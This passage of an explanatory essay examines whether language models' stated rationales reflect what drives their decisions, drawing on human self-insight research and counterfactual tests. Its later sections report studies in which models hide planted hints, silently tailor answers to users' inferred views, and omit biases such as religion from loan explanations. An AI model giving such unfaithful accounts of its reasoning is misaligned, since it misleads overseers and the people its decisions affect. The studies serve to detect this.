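| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 |

All the models tended to overstate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. A hospital that based its procedures on the stated costs would have misjudged how the models behaved, most of all GPT-5 on minimal reasoning. The stated costs described Llama's decisions nearly as well as the fitted costs did, but neither described them well.

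The fitted costs have weaknesses too. Yamin and colleagues appear to have scored them on the same choices used to estimate them, which tends to raise the score. In some tasks, the models also deferred almost every time. A very low cost of deferring predicts those choices almost regardless of how a model weighs missed illnesses against false alarms. The fitted costs can therefore match a high percentage of choices even when *m* is very uncertain.

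The implied costs also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added each model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the models deferred less on the same patients, so the implied cost of deferring was higher. When the researchers told the models which costs to use, the implied costs usually moved in the right direction, though often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved in the wrong direction.

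### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people express, and revealed preferences, which their choices imply. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Alignment Revisited*. They questioned the models on 23 general matters, then presented related choices in context. The rate at which a model endorsed a principle differed from the rate at which it chose in line with that principle by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini.

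Some of that gap comes from the questions. In one example, a model says whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then has to complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". Neither pronoun is neutral, so even a model with no leaning has to pick one. Another item asks whether people put looks above money when they choose partners, and then has the model play a man choosing between two women. Someone could answer yes about people in general and still choose the richer woman without contradicting themselves.

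*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) showed how much the available answers matter. The study tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models compared values in the abstract, which gave a stated ranking, and chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas, which gave a revealed ranking. The study then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlations varied widely between models. When they could also call two values equal or answer "depends" in the abstract comparisons, the correlations rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. But when the models could give these neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlations for many models dropped to around zero or below.

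Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. In the abstract comparisons, this removed weak preferences and kept the firm ones. In the dilemmas, many models gave so many neutral answers that too few choices remained for a stable ranking. A correlation of zero there isn't good evidence that the models act against their stated values, because it may reflect the small number of remaining choices.

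The researchers also put a model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking, and for the Claude models it made the match worse. So telling a model to act on its stated reasons may not make those reasons accurate.

### How fitted weights can mislead

Regression has trouble separating the weights of criteria that rise and fall together. Suppose that in every pair, the applicant with the better repayment history also leads on income by the same amount. The two criteria then contribute (*r* + *i*) times that difference, so the choices depend only on the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.4 and 1.2 predict the same choices as 1.2 and 0.4, but they differ in which criterion matters more. Weller and Barkett use ridge regression, which penalises large weights and would assign 0.8 to each criterion in this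 example. That is reasonable for prediction, but the equal weights come from the penalty, not from the judge's choices.

Invented cases largely avoid this problem because the researcher can vary each criterion independently, as Freedman and Toni did. However, some combinations may be unrealistic, and a judge might treat them differently from real ones. Researchers who use real court cases or loans have to work with whatever correlations the data contain.

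A weighted sum also can't represent a criterion whose importance depends on the others. For example, a model might refuse anyone with a repayment rating of −1 and otherwise decide on income and debt. If few applicants in the sample have that rating, the regression might well produce weights like 0.4, 1.2 and 0.9, which would make income the main reason the model chose A over B. That would be wrong, because the model refused B for having a repayment rating of −1, as it correctly explained when it named repayment history.

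Freedman and Toni checked for such effects with a more flexible method, which estimates a separate probability for each combination of differences between the options. It predicted 80.6% of the choices, hardly more than the weighted sum did, so cut-offs and similar rules probably weren't common in their data. The check isn't very strong, however, because there are 464 possible combinations that involve a trade-off, and the method uses a weighted sum for any missing from the 400 training problems.

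The order of the options can be a bigger problem than either of these. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen3.5 models choose between ways of running a hospital emergency department. Each option included an average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. Longer hours shortened the wait but used more resources. The models answered from the perspective of a patient, a physician or the operations staff, and they saw every pair of options in both orders.

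For the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the regression correctly predicted between 85.5% and 90.3% of choices on new pairs, depending on the role. A formula that used only the order of the options was equally accurate, because both formulas predicted the first option every time. When the researchers reversed a pair, the model picked the same way of running the department in only 19% to 26% of cases. They also included 30 comparisons in which one option had both a shorter wait and fewer opening hours. The model chose the worse option in six of them, and in all six, the better option came second.

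The regression still produced weights for these choices. In the patient role, it gave waiting time 70% of the weight and opening hours 30%, but the estimated range for waiting time ran from 0% to 100%. A reader who saw only these weights and the high accuracy would have had no reason to doubt them, since they look like a reasonable preference for a patient.

The larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, did better. Waiting times and opening hours clearly improved the predictions for the patient and operations roles, but not for the physician role. However, the model still chose the first option between 69% and 82% of the time, while a judge unaffected by order would have chosen it about half the time.

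Both of these studies showed each option first equally often, which keeps order from distorting the weights too much. But order can still decide an individual applicant's case. If applicant A won because A was shown first, the contributions of repayment history, income and debt won't reveal the basis of that decision.

A milder problem arises when the two largest contributions are nearly equal. In the loan example, income contributes 1.2 and repayment history 0.8. If the true weights were 1.0 for income and 0.5 for repayment history, the two contributions would be equal, so a modest error in the estimated weights could change which criterion is identified as the driver. Freedman and Toni sorted their cases by the gap between the two largest contributions. In the quarter with the smallest gaps, the named criterion differed from the driver in 42.0% of cases, compared with 11.0% in the quarter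 with the largest gaps.

So many of the mismatches are close calls in which naming either criterion would be defensible. But part of the improvement in the clear cases is probably automatic, because a large gap often means that only one criterion favoured the chosen option, which makes that criterion easy to name.

Even a regression that predicts well and has none of these faults may not describe how the judge decides. Freedman and Toni's weighted sum and their more flexible method predicted almost the same share of choices but disagreed about the driver in about 7% of problems, so accuracy alone can't determine which was right. Cao and colleagues similarly say that their weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

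A regression can also give weight to the wrong criterion because the right one was left out. If a model favours applicants from certain addresses and people at those addresses earn more, a regression that omits address will attribute the preference to income. The weights would predict the model's choices well when income and address go together, but not for a high earner from another address.

Fitted weights summarise many decisions, so they may not describe the single decision that a rationale usually explains. A model whose choices mostly follow income might still have relied on repayment history when it compared A and B. If the model's rationale cites repayment history, the regression makes that explanation less likely to be true but can't rule it out. Changing that particular case and running it again would give stronger evidence, as would training known weights into a model and then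 prompting it to report them.

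## How accurately human experts report their own reasons

The language models in Freedman and Toni's experiments correctly named what drove their choices 61.0% of the time. To judge whether a doctor or a loan officer would do better, we need to know how accurately people report their own reasons, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Their results range from no accuracy to correlations above 0.8 between what people say mattered to them and what actually did.

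### The dispute over verbal reports

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often infer the reasons for their judgments instead of observing them. In one of their studies, interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly about position, nearly everyone denied that it had affected them, though some may have denied it just to avoid looking silly.

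Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a judgment like theirs. For example, the knit of a stocking is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. Their answer is right whenever the plausible cause is the real one, even if they have no insight into how they made the judgment.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application for a counselling post. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers judged her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each judgment. The researchers found the real effects by comparing the judgments of readers who had seen a fact with those of readers who hadn't. They also asked outsiders, who never saw the application, to guess how such facts would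 affect their own judgments. The table shows the correlations.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were very accurate about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. On the other judgments, readers and outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

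Each of these correlations rests on five facts and compares group averages, so it is weak evidence about any one reader. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some of their subjects may have been right about the main cause. In another study, memorising word pairs such as "ocean-moon" made people more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. So about half of the people who gave the expected word after memorising the pairs would have given it anyway, and someone who explained their answer by saying "Tide is the best-known detergent" could have been correct.

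Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. People can report what they paid attention to if they do so while thinking or very soon afterwards. If they are asked about something they did not pay attention to, they have to infer the answer. Many questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review were of this kind. For example, some were about how people would have reacted to a different version of the experiment, and people could not remember a reaction they had never had. Other questions came too late, or were so easy to answer from general knowledge that people did not need to consult their memories.

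Ericsson and Simon cite evidence that reports can be accurate under better conditions. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, people stated the rule they were following on each trial. They put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But stating a rule and then following it is much easier than reporting how much each of a dozen criteria counted.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and often know the intermediate results of their thinking, which is most of what Ericsson and Simon say people can report. Ericsson and Simon found that people report less about processes that have become automatic through repetition, so an experienced doctor may have less to report than a student. Nisbett and Wilson expected professionals' reports to be fairly accurate where their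 training specifies how much each factor should count and they get regular feedback on whether they are following it.

They based this on earlier studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, which had found serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights but almost always some correspondence. They doubted that even this correspondence showed self-insight, because a stockbroker could have recited the same weights before seeing any stocks. To rule that out, they suggested asking professionals for their weights in advance, or for the weights an average colleague would use.

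### Doctors who overestimate what they use

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, studied how British family doctors (GPs) decide whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. Thirty-five GPs in and around Plymouth saw 130 imaginary patients on a computer, each described by 13 criteria. For each patient, the doctors gave their likelihood of prescribing, from 0% to 100%. The researchers used regression to estimate how much weight each doctor gave each criterion. Straight after the last patient, they asked the doctors to rate how much each criterion had influenced them, from 0 to 10.

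The table covers six of the criteria. The second column shows how many of the 33 doctors with usable data gave ratings that rose with the criterion by a statistically significant amount. The third shows how many of 34 doctors said the criterion made them more likely to prescribe. Fitted weights can range from −1 to 1.

| Criterion | Doctors it influenced | Doctors who said it did | Average fitted weight | Median stated weight |
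|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 31 | 34 | 0.38 | 9 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 28 | 0.15 | 7 |
| Patient's wish for treatment | 16 | 27 | 0.17 | 6 |
| Hardened arteries | 6 | 28 | 0.09 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 7 | 27 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7 | 31 | 0.06 | 7 |

The doctors knew that cholesterol mattered most. But nearly all of them said that family history counted, although it clearly affected the judgments of only seven. They gave family history the same median weight as diabetes, which had more than twice the influence. They rated the patient's wish for treatment slightly lower than family history, although on average it had nearly three times the influence.

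The counts in the second column exaggerate the problem, because a weight can be real but too small to reach significance. With 13 largely unrelated criteria and 130 patients, the smallest significant weight is roughly

2 × √((1 − *R*²) / (130 − 13 − 1))

where *R*² is the share of the variation in a doctor's ratings that the criteria account for. If that share is between 30% and 60%, the threshold is between about 0.16 and 0.12. A doctor with a true weight of 0.1 for family history would usually miss it and appear to have ignored the criterion. The average weights don't depend on this threshold, though, and they also show a large gap between diabetes and family history.

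Most GPs correctly dismissed personality and occupation as irrelevant. In general, a GP who said she hadn't used a criterion probably hadn't, but one who said she had may not have. Ericsson and Simon quote a remark by the psychologist Karl Duncker that a record of someone's thoughts is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. The GPs' reports seem to contradict this, but Duncker was writing about thoughts, while the GPs were reporting what influenced their ratings. A GP can think about a patient's family history and then give the same rating she would have given without it.

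A follow-up, *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (Harries, Evans and Dennis, 2000), supports this interpretation. The researchers recorded which pieces of information 30 GPs selected while making prescribing judgments. The GPs' ratings of how much each piece influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what their judgments depended on. Harries and colleagues suggest that doctors may know how much attention they paid to each criterion, as Ericsson and Simon's theory would predict.

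In a separate study, 32 GPs tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included other doctors' policies. GPs who had good self-insight but struggled to express it in numbers might have recognised their fitted weights more easily than their stated ones, or at least recognised both. The GPs were no better at identifying their stated policies than their fitted ones. That result alone can't establish how much insight they had, because they could have been equally good or equally bad at both tasks.

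An expert who says "I considered her family history" may be telling the truth even if the family history didn't influence the decision. Written reasons often fail to separate what the expert considered from what affected the decision. A loan officer who lists everything she reviewed in an applicant's file may be honestly reporting what she paid attention to, while the applicant reads the list as an explanation of why the loan was refused.

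### Bail decisions that followed earlier decisions

A professional's judgment can also depend on factors outside the official criteria. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, Dhami (2003) compared how well two models predicted judges' bail decisions in two courts. One was a complex model based on due process, in which a judge weighs the relevant facts of the case. The other was a simple heuristic based on what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, such as "if any of them was against unconditional bail, impose conditions". The heuristic predicted the decisions better in both courts.

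Dhami describes the judges as "passing the buck". The earlier decisions weren't significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, so the judges weren't simply getting the relevant facts second-hand. The police might still have responded to something the researcher didn't record, such as a defendant's behaviour on arrest. Also, a formula fitted to judges' decisions may predict them well without describing how the judges reach them.

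This analysis compares the decisions with a legal ideal, not with the judges' stated weights, so it doesn't measure self-insight. But it shows how a professional rationale could go wrong. Suppose a judge followed the prosecution's request and then cited the seriousness of the offence. Lawyers would find the reason plausible, and it might well justify the decision, but it would not be faithful.

### People who report their weights well

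Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much more accurate self-reports among ordinary Americans. They recruited 300 people online for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described in a table of nine criteria, and then reported how much each criterion had mattered. The average correlation between the weights a person stated and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

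These figures are far above what specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted a higher figure.

Morris and colleagues attribute earlier work's pessimism partly to its method. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone adds up weighted criteria, but that model best described only 40% of the participants in Morris and colleagues' study. The others used shortcuts, such as deciding by a single criterion or treating all the criteria they cared about as equally important. The study fitted each person's choices with whichever method described them best. If a researcher fits a full set of graded weights to someone who uses a shortcut, that person's accurate report can look wrong.

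Morris and colleagues also used a version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them for accurately estimating that participant's weights. These observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants themselves. The participants may have had some direct awareness of how they chose. They may also have relied on what they knew of their own tastes, such as a dislike of small rooms, although people with more experience choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

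Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the criteria. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about introspection didn't predict who would do well.

### Why the results differ

The GPs and the home-seekers differed in several ways, so the studies can't isolate a cause. One difference is that people choosing a home only have to satisfy their own preferences, so if location decides the matter, they have no reason to claim they cared about the kitchen. A doctor, however, knows that family history ought to count, and leaving it out of the stated reasons would look like a mistake.

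Nisbett and Wilson expected professional norms to make reports more accurate, because training would shape both the judgment and the account of it. In Plymouth, medical knowledge seems to have shaped the account more than the judgment. But these doctors had little of the guidance and feedback Nisbett and Wilson had in mind. The great majority told Evans and colleagues that they had no protocol for treating raised cholesterol or didn't follow the one they had. GPs also rarely find out whether a particular prescription prevented a heart attack.

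However, the doctors did more than repeat textbook knowledge. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, yet 19 of them said they would be less likely to prescribe the drug to a smoker. Some thought smoking would outweigh any benefit from the drug, and some wanted to withhold treatment until the patient changed. Others asked why they should help someone unwilling to help themselves. The regression confirmed that smoking had a significant negative effect on prescribing for 11 doctors.

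The number of criteria people use probably matters more than the number available, which was 13 for the doctors and nine for the home-seekers. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single criterion, which is easy to report. But without them, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82, and for films the average fell only from 0.57 to 0.52. Evans and colleagues think that weighing so many medical risks at once was too complex for the doctors. If so, the doctors may have intended to use family history but failed to do so consistently.

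Timing can't explain much of the difference, because both groups gave their reports at the end of a long series of cases. Neither procedure was ideal by Ericsson and Simon's standards, since both asked people to summarise many decisions instead of recalling one. But Morris and colleagues told their participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which may have helped. Delay matters more outside the laboratory. A judge who writes up her reasons weeks after a hearing may have forgotten some of what influenced her, and Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time.

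Inconsistent judgment can make self-insight look worse than it is. If a doctor would rate the same patient differently on another day, her fitted weights will be unreliable, and even a perfect report won't match them closely. The standard formula for this effect is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of fitted weights)

Reliability is the correlation between the weights from two sessions with the same person. If the true correlation between stated and fitted weights were 0.8, and their reliabilities were 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.51. Inconsistency may therefore account for some of the gap between individual doctors' stated and fitted weights. It can't easily explain why family history had so much less influence than diabetes on average, because random variation should reduce both weights in about the same proportion.

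A regression may also use the wrong criteria, or the right ones measured badly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how important seven qualities of chatbot answers were to them and then rated real answers. People who cared more about one quality than about the others didn't favour answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of it, but they did favour answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. The same people can therefore appear to have poor or reasonable self-insight, depending on how researchers measure the qualities they say they value.

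This can't explain the GPs' errors very well, because the criteria were on their screens. It is a much bigger problem for essays or legal arguments. An examiner might truthfully say that she rewarded good reasoning, even though her impression of it depended partly on length. In Chen and colleagues' data, length, formatting and refusals, which the survey never asked about, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the text measures of the seven qualities. More specific statements were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, but their general priorities didn't predict this.

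Professional norms seem to best explain why the GPs overclaimed, because they did so mostly on criteria that doctors are supposed to use. A stronger test would have the same doctors choose treatments and homes, and report how much weight they gave each criterion in both choices.

### Expert rationales as a reference standard

An expert's written rationale is a self-report, not a verified record of how the expert decided. Researchers who score a model's explanation by its similarity to an expert's rationale are comparing two accounts, either of which may misstate the reasons behind the judgment.

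Two accounts can be similar even when both are wrong. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, readers' reports about liking the applicant correlated at 0.89 with outsiders' guesses, but at −0.31 with the real effects. The readers and outsiders agreed because they shared beliefs about what makes people likeable. A model trained on human writing has had many chances to learn such beliefs, along with what doctors and lenders say about their work. It could therefore produce a rationale very close to an expert's without deciding as the expert does.

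A low score can also mislead. Suppose a loan officer writes that she chose option A because of repayment history, income, low debt and years in the same job, but only the first two affect her decisions. Zhou and colleagues' method counts how many of the expert's steps a rationale supports. A model that cites only the first two factors would therefore score 0.5, while one that cites all four would score 1, even though the shorter rationale describes the officer's decisions better.

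Expert rationales are still useful as a standard of justification. The steps that Zhou and colleagues' physicians wrote contain medical claims that others can check, and a rationale that omits an important one may be inadequate regardless of how the physicians themselves think. But to test whether a model reasons as experts do, researchers need more than the experts' accounts. They could give experts and models the same cases, estimate from the decisions how much weight each group gave to each factor, and ask both groups to state their weights. Observers who had seen the decisions could then guess the weights, to show whether either group's stated weights were more accurate than an outsider's guesses.

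Existing figures can't replace such a study. Freedman and Toni scored models' reports about single choices, whereas Morris and colleagues' correlations compare whole sets of weights across many choices. A person might know her weights well in general and still name the wrong factor as decisive in a close case.

### What accountability adds

Professionals often have to defend their rationales. A loan officer who rejects an applicant for a poor repayment record may have to explain to her manager why she approved someone with a worse record last week. An appeal court can review a judge's reasons, and later litigants can quote them. These checks give a human rationale some value even if its author has poor insight into how they made the decision.

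Questioning can expose a weak justification or a fact that the author overlooked, but it is less effective at uncovering causes. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Latané and Darley, who found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. The researchers asked their subjects about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and the subjects always denied that the presence of others had affected them. Ericsson and Simon's work suggests asking soon after the decision about that particular case and what the person was attending to.

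An appeal mostly tests whether a decision can be justified, so if a bail judge had followed the prosecution and then written sound reasons, the decision would probably be upheld. The prospect of an appeal may also encourage people to leave out reasons that would be hard to defend. Some GPs told researchers that they saw little point in helping smokers who wouldn't help themselves, but they would presumably be less willing to write that in a letter to the patient.

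Comparison with past rulings is a better test of faithfulness because it checks a stated reason against other decisions. If a tribunal says that a late payment outweighs a high income, the parties in the next case can hold it to that. Over time, the tribunal may start to decide as it said it did, which would make its rationales more faithful by changing its decisions. This resembles the continuing feedback that Nisbett and Wilson thought would make professionals' reports accurate. But consistency between decisions isn't always a good sign. In the courts Dhami studied, the judges' decisions were consistent with those of the police and prosecution, apparently because the judges relied on them.

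An organisation can apply much of the same scrutiny to a model's rationale. A reviewer can check whether the reasons support the verdict, and software can compare them with thousands of earlier decisions, which no appeal court could do. The organisation can also question the model as often as it likes, but the answers are more generated text and need the same checks.

Human experts and models differ mainly in what happens after a check fails. A loan officer can lose her job, and she will probably remember why a court overturned her decision. When a model made the decision, the lender bears the legal consequences, and the correction doesn't carry over to the next applicant unless someone changes the prompt, the rules or the model. A model also doesn't necessarily follow its own past rulings, so the lender has to supply them or train the model on them, and then check that they affect its decisions.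 If the lender switches to another model, the record of past reasons may not describe how the new model decides.

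## Changing the case to test the stated reason

A loan officer who has just compared A and B can't judge them afresh with one detail changed, because she remembers her decision. A model can judge the pair hundreds of times, each time in a new conversation with no record of the others. A lender can therefore test the reason a model gave for a single choice, whereas fitted weights only summarise many choices.

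In a counterfactual test, the lender first records the verdict and rationale, and writes down what the rationale implies about an altered version of the case. It then changes only one feature, runs both versions several times, and compares the change in the verdicts with the prediction. A rationale such as "A is the stronger applicant overall" can't fail this test, because it implies nothing about any particular change.

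### Two edits to the loan example

In AHP, the lender's model stated weights of 0.54 for repayment history, 0.30 for income and 0.16 for low debt. The weights fitted to its choices were 0.4, 1.2 and 0.9. Both sets put A ahead, but A's lead comes mainly from repayment history under the stated weights and mainly from income under the fitted weights. The table shows what each set predicts if the lender gives B the same rating as A on one of those two criteria.

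| Version of the case | A's lead, stated weights | A's lead, fitted weights | A's probability, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.22 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| Repayment history equal | 0.14 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| Income equal | 0.92 | −0.1 | 0.475 |

Making income equal is a more informative test than making repayment history equal, even though the model's rationale named repayment history and played down income. With equal income, A should still win comfortably if the stated weights are right, while the fitted weights make B the slight favourite. With equal repayment history, A stays ahead under both sets of weights, so another win for A wouldn't show which set is right.

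One run of each version isn't enough. Even if the fitted weights are exactly right, the model will pick A both before and after the income edit about 36% of the time (0.75 × 0.475). With *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / *n* + 0.475 × 0.525 / *n*)

With 10 runs this is 0.21, so the expected drop of 0.275 could easily be luck. With 50 runs it is 0.09, and the drop is nearly three times that.

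The lender could also make income equal by lowering A's rating instead of raising B's. The two edits have the same effect in a weighted sum, but may not in a model that uses cut-offs. If the model refuses anyone with a repayment rating of −1, raising B's rating removes the reason for refusing her, while lowering A's should make the model refuse both. Trying both edits is an easy way to detect such rules.

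### Planting an influence

A lender often doesn't know which unmentioned feature to change. Researchers avoid this problem by adding an influence themselves and checking whether it appears in the explanation. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the explanations.

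Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long reasoning trace before they answer. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with and without hints towards a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of added text. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning trace in each of these cases openly depended on the hint. Overall, 69.7% did, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

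Young also scored the traces with a second method, in which software searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and three other LLMs judged the traces where the software found none. The table gives the percentage of traces that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

| Source of the hint | Claude's judgment | Phrase search, then three LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
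| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| An automated grader's expected answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Whether a trace passes can depend on the scoring method. The phrase search passes a trace that mentions the professor, claims to work the problem out independently and then gives the professor's answer. Claude might reasonably fail the same trace for presenting the professor's opinion as irrelevant. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice the figure from Chen's group. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

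In a rougher keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select one answer, so the final answers had little need to mention anything else. The gap still matters to a lender because a refusal letter will probably draw on the final answer rather than the trace.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, planted subtler cues about what the user would like to hear. For example, a model might answer a question about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees after seeing evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model had supposedly used. When an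 answer matched the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. Mentioning the preference wasn't enough to count.

All 15 models recorded such a decision less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the same text came from a tool. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. A lender's model that retrieves an applicant's file could therefore follow a branch manager's hint in an old email and leave less sign of that than if the manager had typed the hint into the prompt.

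Some of the matches may have been coincidences, though, with no tailoring to record. Answers matched the preference between 43% and 58% of the time, and each question appeared with both preferences, so a model unaffected by the preferences would also have matched fairly often.

### Changing concepts in realistic cases

Planted hints show whether a model discloses an influence the researcher invented. A lender also needs to know whether the model discloses the influence of information that belongs in the application. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares how much each concept in a case affects the model's answer with how often its explanations cite that concept. A concept is a piece of information, such as a candidate's age, rather than a particular word.

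In the researchers' opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender. Each explanation sounds sensible on its own, so gender's influence is visible only when the results are compared.

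To measure a concept's effect, Matton and colleagues calculate how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. For a choice between two applicants, if A's probability is *p* before the change and *q* after it, the effect is

effect = *q* · ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) · ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

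If a concept has several alternative values, its effect is the average over them. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation, across concepts, between a concept's effect and how often the model's explanations cite it. The table applies this to the loan example, using the fitted weights and invented citation rates.

| Criterion made equal | A's probability (0.75 before) | Effect | Explanations that cite it |
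|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 0.57 | 0.07 | 90% |
| Income | 0.475 | 0.17 | 40% |
| Low debt | 0.88 | 0.05 | 20% |

The correlation is about −0.1, so the citation rates say almost nothing about which criteria affect the choice.

Matton and colleagues also tested three models on 30 medical licensing questions about individual patients. They removed concepts instead of changing them, because the significance of a slightly different test result can be hard to assess. They collected 50 responses to each version. Faithfulness was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking of the three models is unreliable.

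In one question, Claude had to choose the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice, was alert on arrival and refused fluids and hospital meals. Its explanations always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its choice, and nearly always cited her refusal of treatment, which had an effect of 0.10. They never cited her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect, 0.32. A doctor could find every cited fact in the case description and still misjudge what had influenced Claude's choice.

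*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes an automated search for such omissions. An LLM reads a few cases and proposes concepts that might affect the decision, and software then produces versions of each case with and without those concepts. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 ruled on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. It approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application associated them with a minority religion. For one pair of otherwise identical applications, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and acceptable in the other.

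Where the verdict changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. Many of those changes were probably due to chance, since the model judged each version only once, so it did not necessarily leave out the real reason in all the other responses. If the researchers calculated their significance level with the standard formula for their test, the verdict changed in roughly 350 pairs, about 220 times in favour of the minority religion and 130 times against it. The average effect is well established, but it is uncertain whether religion made the difference for a particular applicant.

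### Predicting decisions from an explanation

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do in other cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this property, called simulatability. A second model, the predictor, sees a case, the first model's answer and a similar case. It predicts the answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

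normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of a possible 20 points. A negative gain means the explanation misled the predictor. In the loan example, a predictor who believed the stated weights would expect A to win after the income edit and would be wrong slightly more often than right.

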